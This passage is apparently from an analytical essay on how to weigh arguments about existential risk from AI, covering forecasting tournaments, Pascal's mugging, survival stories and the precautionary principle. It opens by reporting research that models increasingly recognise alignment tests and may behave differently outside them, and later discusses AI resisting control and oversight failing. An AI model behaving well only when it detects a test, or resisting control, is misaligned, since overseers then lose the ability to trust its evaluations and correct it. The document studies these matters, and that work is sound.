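This evidence is becoming harder to collect. In METR's *Notes*, a series from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of models' alignment and 36 of their abilities. They found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the environment looks fake. A model that behaves well in an alignment test may therefore behave differently elsewhere.

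### Could advanced AI cure most diseases?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Some people conclude from such hopes that companies should build advanced AI as fast as they can. This is a positive mere possibility argument, and it should be treated the same way as the negative one.

Advanced AI might lead to cures, but it could also help someone create new diseases or poisons. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. A mere chance of cures is therefore not enough to justify building advanced AI as fast as possible. Defenders of building it that fast can reply that disease certainly kills tens of millions of people every year. That is a strong reason to want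 cures, but it doesn't establish how many of those deaths advanced AI would prevent.

The test of alternative causes is more damaging. Specialised AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already help biologists and are not going to take over the world. If such systems and ordinary research could cure most diseases about as soon as more dangerous AI could, curing disease would be no reason to build the more dangerous kind.

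Some evidence suggests that ordinary research will be slow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. This somewhat supports the argument for advanced AI, but it also supports investing in better specialised tools. And even a brilliant AI system could not tell what a drug does to people over five years without some way to observe or predict it reliably.

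The claim about cures would be more than a mere possibility if drugs designed by general AI systems succeeded in large trials more often than other drugs, and if specialised systems could not match that success rate. Until then, anyone who dismisses loss of control as speculation but treats future cures as a settled benefit makes Hansson's second mistake, as does anyone who does the reverse.

### Novelty, spread and hindsight

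In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a longer procedure. People first search for possibilities that support different conclusions. Scientists then try to make these possibilities more precise or refute them, which may rule some out before anyone applies the tests.

Arguments that survive deserve more weight if the possible effect is new, has no clear limits in space or time, or interferes with a complex system. A permanent loss of control over advanced AI meets all three criteria. People have no experience of it, copies of a model could spread worldwide, and the model might disrupt economies that nobody fully understands. A toxic drug-carrying device looks less serious, because it would mostly harm the patients who received it and doctors could stop using it.

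The last step is to imagine looking back on the decision from each possible future, and to look for a course of action that people could still defend, given what they knew when they chose it. A government would struggle to defend letting companies release untested models after a permanent loss of control, or banning AI from medicine if the models proved harmless and patients had died waiting. It could more easily defend allowing medical research while requiring tests of whether people can control the most capable models. In harder cases, every option might look indefensible in at least one future, and people would still have to decide which futures deserve more weight.

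### Thorstad on runaway self-improvement

Some arguments about loss of control rely on Good's idea that self-improving machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that anyone who predicts such an explosion carries a heavy burden of proof, because a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that it isn't enough to say that nothing rules it out.

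He gives several reasons for doubt:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by greatly increasing their research effort, because research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.
- **One slow step can delay the whole process.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
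- **Growth needs physical resources.** Factories, energy and minerals take time to obtain, and transistors cannot shrink forever.
- **More computing power brings smaller gains than people expect.** Exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that steep growth will continue. In 1960 researchers projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

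AI has advanced a lot since he wrote. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but newer ones speed them up (METR, 2026). METR then spent three months inside Anthropic (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). It concluded in November 2026 that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop it from going further.

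Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI must have sped up the research itself by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on chips and data that AI assistance does not directly supply. OpenAI's figures also suggest a speedup. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error of OpenAI's basic models in predicting unseen computer code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

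This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it does not establish an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's main objection to an earlier argument by the philosopher David Chalmers was that we cannot infer from fast growth at one moment that growth will stay fast through many rounds of improvement. By Thorstad's arithmetic, if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Doubling the pace once would cut that to ten years, which is dramatic but still much longer than 18 months. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that no AI system could yet design its successor without human help.

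A weaker claim needs less evidence. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change models' abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. The evidence from 2026 makes that weaker claim much more than a mere possibility. Thorstad would still want proof that such systems could gain enough power to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, and faster research doesn't provide that. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's conclusion about the cause of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence.

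### Do long-term worries distract from present harms?

Nordmann's claim that imagined futures crowd out the present has become a common objection to talk of existential risk from AI, and it appears in the 2023 *Nature* editorial. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

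They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives already had influence because they had money, and the tobacco and energy industries used their influence to play down risks. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

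Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that present and future harms always compete for attention, since a rule meant for present harms may also reduce future ones. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might reduce discrimination but do nothing about loss of control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

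The example of Newsom's veto is out of date, because he signed SB 53 the following year. Two weeks later, he also signed a law requiring makers of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's legislators evidently had time for both subjects, though we can't tell from this what else they would have done without SB 53.

### What the survey experiments measured

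In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines shown to each group differed in content rather than tone.

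Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
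| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. Participants in every group still thought immediate harm more likely. Only the drop of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

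Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that people respond more to nearer problems. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with issues like jobs, relationships and mental health. They add that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. If so, those campaigns seem unlikely to have pushed other worries out of most people's minds.

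These experiments cannot show what happens to budgets or legislative time. A participant can rate every risk as high, but a senator who spends a morning on extinction risk cannot spend it on biased hiring software. Participants also answered after reading a few headlines once, whereas officials and journalists may hear the same warnings for years. To measure distraction in government, researchers would have to track hearings, staff and grants over time and estimate how they would have developed without the warnings.

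### AlgorithmWatch's case for accountability first

A 2025 AlgorithmWatch position paper that Müller and Spielkamp helped to write raises a version of the objection that surveys cannot settle. When some people set priorities by multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any present harm, including human rights violations. The paper argues that long-term and present concerns could in theory support each other, but not while one side uses a method that always puts the long-term risk first.

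AlgorithmWatch also objects that this method's probabilities are experts' opinions about something unprecedented, yet look as objective as the odds of a coin toss. It adds that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. AlgorithmWatch would rather assess how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights, investigate their effects on workers and communities, and check safeguards against election misinformation, as it did in Germany and Switzerland.

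This is a fair criticism of people who rank every cause by its expected effect on the far future. It applies less to those who fear for people alive today. The paper also says that existential risk is a convenient subject for companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. That may be true of talking about the risk and funding research on it, but OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 suggests that companies see rules on catastrophic risk as a burden.

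AlgorithmWatch also offers a long-term reason to deal with present harms. Violations of rights could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate, and without cooperation governments could fail to prevent an existential catastrophe. As it stands, this is also a mere possibility argument, and the paper acknowledges that parts of its case need more research. The argument does fairly well on the test of alternative effects, because protecting people's rights is unlikely to make a catastrophe more probable. But democracies can decline for many reasons unrelated to AI, so to pass the test of alternative causes, the argument needs evidence that harm from AI makes a difference to whether they decline.

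## Whether small or unreliable probabilities can justify action

A small chance of a terrible outcome can be a reason to act, even if only people alive today count. Homeowners buy fire insurance although most houses never burn down. AlgorithmWatch objects to the argument that a 1% chance of extinction outweighs everything else because so many future lives depend on it, but the case for acting on small risks doesn't have to count future lives.

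Price sums this up in the slogan "big bang, low bar". The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He wants a phrase as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that people notice when someone makes the mistake.

Price concludes that the two sides of the debate over AI risk carry unequal burdens of proof. People who want governments to take the risk seriously need to show only that it isn't negligible, while those who want to set it aside have to show that it is extremely unlikely, and must allow for the chance that they are wrong. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* lacked the expertise to meet that second burden.

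Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, to suggest how low the threshold should be. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk to the whole species that we should accept from AI. The limit would amount to a ban if it were a condition for building a highly capable AI system, because nobody could show that such a system is that safe. It is much less demanding as a test of which risks deserve attention. The slogan covers both uses because it doesn't mention the burdens each response would impose.

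### What a response costs and how much risk it removes

The error-cost threshold can separate study from restriction once it includes how much of the risk a measure would remove. With p again the probability of the harm if nobody acts, a measure that costs K whether or not it turns out to be needed, and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, is worthwhile when

p > K/(r × L).

If we value each of the roughly 8 billion people alive at $1 million, human extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, without counting future generations.

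| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $10 billion | One tenth | 1 in 80,000 |
| Restriction on AI development | $1 trillion | One tenth | 1 in 800 |
| Research programme that achieves little | $10 billion | One thousandth | 1 in 800 |

All these figures are illustrative. American regulators usually value a life at more than $10 million, which would lower every threshold at least tenfold, and nobody knows how much risk a given measure would remove. But the comparison between the first two rows doesn't depend on the value of a life. If two measures remove the same share of the risk and one costs a hundredth as much, a probability a hundred times smaller is enough to justify it. Research can therefore normally be justified at a lower probability than restriction, unless the research achieves very little.

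### Pascal's mugging

A problem with the formula is that its threshold falls towards zero as L grows, so a sufficiently terrible story could justify any sacrifice. Suppose an unarmed stranger threatens to kill a quadrillion people in another universe by magic unless you give him your wallet. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he can do it, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so by the formula you should hand over the wallet. If you put the chance lower, he can name a larger number of victims.

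This is Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Price accepts that it is a reasonable objection to his slogan. He replies that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the problem doesn't arise for AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny".

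The appeal to expertise gives a reason to dismiss the stranger, who has none. It helps less when experts disagree, as Price admits they do about AI. He is also sceptical of experts who dismiss the risk, because he thinks they bear the higher burden of proof. If expertise counts mainly when it supports alarm, a few alarmed experts could demand almost anything. Experts in building AI systems also may not know how likely those systems are to kill everyone.

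How strong Price's second reply is depends on how well supported its probabilities are. The stranger could claim a 10% chance of carrying out his threat, but nobody would believe him, because he has no basis for the figure.

A limit on L is a more reliable defence. If we count only people alive today, the loss cannot exceed $8,000 trillion on the figures above, and a one in a trillion chance of extinction would justify spending at most $8,000. But this limit requires ignoring future generations, which many people who worry about existential risk would refuse to do.

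### Narayanan and Kapoor on existential risk estimates

Whether AI risk escapes Pascal's mugging thus depends on whether the claimed probabilities have a basis. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they don't. They consider three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to look at similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Car insurers do this with accidents. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

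A forecaster could instead use a theory. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such a system.

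That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting numbers guesses. They suspect that the guesses are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

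An incomplete list of possible harms may be an even more basic problem than missing data. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that people need a list of what could happen before they can assign probabilities, and that nobody has thought of many of the possible harms from AI. They propose that some teams write detailed scenarios of catastrophe while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

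This would probably make the discussion of AI risks more concrete. But the insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate what the bomb would cost if it went off, which is easier than estimating how likely it is to go off. Underwriters estimating the chance of a loss of control over AI would have no more past cases to work from than anyone else.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most elaborate attempt to estimate existential risks by judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 people from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions.

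Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on such questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

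The table gives the median forecasts reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and by Narayanan and Kapoor. In these forecasts, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
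| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so the forecasts may partly reflect how dangerous each person thinks the world is in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how widely the estimates vary. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph, at least a hundredfold difference. That comparison uses the high end of one group and the low end of the other. The medians differ about eightfold, which is still a lot for people who had spent months discussing the same questions.

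The expert sample was also unusual. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half the experts dropped out. The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but the organisers had not tested this.

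### Why track records reveal so little about rare risks

When forecasters can't justify their numbers, their past accuracy isn't a good reason to trust them about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. Two forecasters predict separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true probability, but one always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. For an event with a one in a million chance, the second forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high.

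A forecaster who gives one-in-a-million events a 1% chance would score hardly any worse than one who gives them the correct probability. Under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, the penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When a one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, and the second's is practically zero. But when either of them correctly gives an event a 30% chance, the penalty is 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so luck on ordinary questions affects their scores far more than the exaggeration does.

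Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that two forecasters would each have to make about a trillion predictions before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of a better Brier score. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would still require about a hundred million. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure about a rare risk therefore has a reason to report the higher end of their range.

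Exaggeration is easier to detect if we look only at rare events. Suppose someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that was only about 5%. But we can't test forecasts of a loss of control over AI this way, because nobody can assemble 300 comparable risks.

### Doing nothing also relies on a probability

Doubts about the estimates don't automatically favour leaving AI unrestricted. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted the policies to also help if the risk turned out to be high.

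Price adds that when people can't avoid a choice, they must rely on whatever rough probabilities they have, because doing nothing is one of the options. On the illustrative figures above, a government that refuses to fund the more effective research programme is acting as though the risk were below 1 in 80,000, even if it never states a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether policymakers put the risk at 1% or 0.01%. With the same figures, the $10 billion research programme is worthwhile at either probability, but the $1 trillion restriction is worthwhile only at 1%. Their criticism is therefore much stronger against restriction than against research. They think a government owes people a justification before it limits their freedom, a concern that hardly applies to a research grant.

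*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay addressed to philosophers who dismiss AI risk, argues for acting on a low probability. It proposes that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. The essay concludes that the risk deserves urgent research and precautions, but leaves open what the precautions should be.

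One commenter demanded extraordinary evidence, as Thorstad does, and added that current AI technology was not leading towards superintelligence. Another objected that nobody could prove the 1% estimate wrong, because five uneventful years would be consistent with it. The same is true of the much lower figure that a sceptic needs. After the progress of 2026, 1% looks modest.

However, the risk of extinction also depends on how likely superintelligent AI would be to destroy humanity. If that chance were one in ten, a 1% chance of superintelligence would mean a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. On the illustrative figures, that would justify the research but not quite the $1 trillion restriction. The essay's argument for research is convincing, but anyone who wants expensive precautions needs to say more about how superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

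### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasters have consistently underestimated AI progress. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on three tests of knowledge and reasoning and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given it 24.6%. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

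Experts and superforecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than existed by 2024. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer superforecasters' estimates of AI risk to those of AI experts.

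The errors continued after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had been the most mistaken, AI experts had done better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude came less than two years later. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

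Some forecasts were more accurate. In a survey about progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, although respondents underestimated progress in cybersecurity by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a prominent scenario, described a rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

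Someone who predicts AI progress well may still be a poor judge of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy scores in the tournament and their estimates of long-term risks. The answer to a question about a mathematics test depends on how quickly AI improves, but the chance of extinction also depends on whether developers can control very capable systems and how governments respond to early failures. A forecaster can learn little about either from knowing how AI is trained.

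But the forecasting errors are still relevant to estimates of existential risk. Superforecasters who gave low estimates in 2022 mainly because advanced AI seemed far away should now raise them, while those who were confident that people would keep control have no such reason to.

Policymakers also need to know what a measure would change, which is the r in the formula. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are now studying predictions of cause and effect in a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, which nobody can do with a restriction on AI.

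### Survival stories

Most arguments about extinction begin with a story of how AI could destroy humanity, which critics then call speculative. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead asks optimists to explain how humanity would survive. Its first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and its second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

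| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI | AI keeps improving, and companies invest heavily in it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans such AI | Every country has to agree, though each would gain by carrying on |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us | They may compete with people for resources and resist control |
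| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Safety methods would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time |

Cappelen and colleagues say this approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who can no longer just criticise other people's stories. They treat the four as successive layers of protection. To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply together the probabilities that each layer fails given that all the earlier ones have failed.

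If each of four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance of working would put the chance of destruction at 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each layer 10% would put it at about 66%. A ninefold difference in their estimates for each layer produces a 6,561-fold difference in their estimates of the chance of destruction.

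Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's figures are unreasonably high and that the overall risk is at least 5%. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a technical or cultural plateau will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To bring the total risk below 5%, they would also have to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful. But Cappelen and colleagues' estimate covers several thousand years and includes a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy, so it isn't comparable with the tournament's figures for extinction by 2100.

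The method helps identify where people disagree. An optimist who says the risk is 1 in 10,000 has to be very confident in at least one layer, and others can ask why. But splitting one unreliable probability into four doesn't supply the missing evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor could make the same objection to each of the four. The reframing also doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Destruction requires all the survival stories to fail, so someone who predicts destruction has as much to explain as someone who predicts survival.

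The result also depends on which survival stories people include. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that there could be others, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining dangerous ones. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance of coming true would halve the 6.25% estimate to about 3%. In their published replies, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives only an upper limit but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away. This comparison offers limited support, because people have experience of friends missing parties but none of a civilisation living alongside superintelligent AI.

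### Risks that build up gradually

The philosopher Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, objects that the model suits sudden disasters better than gradual ones. AI could slowly weaken the economic, political and military systems people depend on, until a shock makes them fail together. She compares this to a financial crisis, in which banks become more fragile for years before anything goes wrong. If the risk builds up this way, a technical plateau might not save humanity, because many moderately capable systems could together cause the damage.

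Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model allows for this because it covers thousands of years. If fairly weak AI led to extinction over several centuries, they would not count that as a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent but makes it harder to use, because nobody could tell from the abilities of today's AI whether progress had stopped at a safe level.

Vredenburgh also sees a problem for any rule that requires caution only above a certain probability. Each new AI system might add too little risk to reach the threshold, even though together they would exceed it. For example, if each of 100 new models added a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the total would be about 1%. With a threshold of 1 in 800, a regulator who considered the models one at a time would not act on any of them.

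Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is a serious political difficulty. They answer that each year of development also makes further development more likely, as society comes to depend on AI. They argue that an ideal decision-maker would count this indirect risk too.

A threshold that varies with cost would avoid part of the problem. If stopping all 100 models would cost $1 trillion, stopping one might cost about $10 billion. On the same illustrative assumptions, the threshold for a single model would be 1 in 80,000, and each model's added risk of 1 in 10,000 would exceed it. But the regulator would have to recognise an added risk that small, and existing forecasts are far too imprecise for that.

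## The precautionary principle and whether it reverses the burden

Supporters of the precautionary principle offer it for cases where governments must decide about a danger whose probability nobody can estimate well enough to compare with a threshold. West German officials developed the idea in the 1970s in response to problems such as acid rain and pollution of the North Sea, and people often summarise it as "better safe than sorry". Only some versions make developers prove that a technology is safe, although many people think the principle always does.

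### The parts of a precautionary rule

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, breaks every version of the principle into a harm condition (how bad the harm must be), a knowledge condition (how much people must know about it) and a recommended precaution. One version might ban any activity that could cause irreversible harm. A milder one might require replacing the activity with an alternative, where feasible, if some scientific evidence points to irreversible harm.

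The two best-known versions of the precautionary principle are Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) and the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) from the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American nonprofit. A group of 32 scientists, lawyers, campaigners and others agreed on the Wingspread statement in Wisconsin.

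| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm must be | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment |
| How much people must know | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects may remain unproven |
| What they must do | Not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures |
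| Who bears the burden of proof | Not stated | The proponent of the activity |

Principle 15 rules out only one reason for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty. A government can comply and still do nothing, for instance because every available measure costs too much. Some critics call such versions of the precautionary principle trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before acting.

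Some people use uncertainty as a reason to wait. The law professor John McGinnis has argued that governments should postpone regulation aimed at existential risk from AI until regulators know more. Principle 15 would rule out that argument if it applied to AI. It would not rule out his other argument, that regulation would sacrifice large and certain benefits, because that is a claim about cost. Steel adds that even a weak version of the precautionary principle affects how governments decide, because it excludes any method that fails when scientists can't supply probabilities. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis often fails in that situation.

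The Wingspread Statement reverses the burden of proof, but it doesn't set a standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a misconception that proponents must prove safety with absolute certainty. They have to prove it to some threshold, which somebody still has to choose. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, chose an extreme threshold in testimony to the US Senate in 2002. He wanted governments to prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence showed that the damage "will not occur". No developer of advanced AI could meet that standard, and neither could makers of ordinary products such as bicycles.

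Even under the Wingspread Statement, critics would in practice first have to produce some evidence that an activity "raises threats of harm" before its proponent had to show that it was safe. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri would make this division explicit by requiring opponents to provide some evidence that serious or irreversible harm could occur, and proponents to provide information about the activity to get it approved.

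### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He defined strong versions as those that demand regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. He argued that because regulation also creates possible risks, such a rule forbids regulating, doing nothing, and everything in between.

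The replacement of CFCs shows how a precaution can create risks. Some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, many are greenhouse gases, and some cost far more, which could slow the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. Anyone who had to avoid every possible risk could not have kept CFCs or replaced them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the harms of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This is a good defence of Principle 15 but a weaker one of the Wingspread Statement, which has no minimum level of harm.

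Some defenders of the principle would ignore any threat if the evidence for it falls below a fixed minimum. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm passes that minimum. He also rejects the suggestion that people should consider only the danger they set out to prevent. A hospital that gives antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection can't ignore the chance that it is breeding resistant bacteria.

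In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein defends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He thinks a large margin of safety makes sense for these risks, but that regulators should still choose the cheapest effective measure. People who cite the book against all regulation of existential risk from AI therefore go further than he does.

### Steel's consistency test

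Steel answers Sunstein with a requirement he calls consistency. The version of the principle that someone uses to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. If it does, they have to change the version or choose a different precaution.

A rule against any activity that could possibly cause human extinction cannot justify a ban on advanced AI, because it would prohibit the ban too. Advanced AI could possibly cause extinction, but so could banning it, if a pandemic arrived that only advanced AI could have stopped.

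The campaigner could then tighten the knowledge condition by requiring a detailed mechanism and some evidence that it operates. Loss of control arguably meets that condition. The pandemic story doesn't, because nobody has identified a disease that only advanced AI could stop. However, a worldwide ban that governments enforced by threatening war might still fail the test, because a war between nuclear powers could also be catastrophic and people understand very well how one could start. A rule requiring developers to test whether they can control a model would pass easily.

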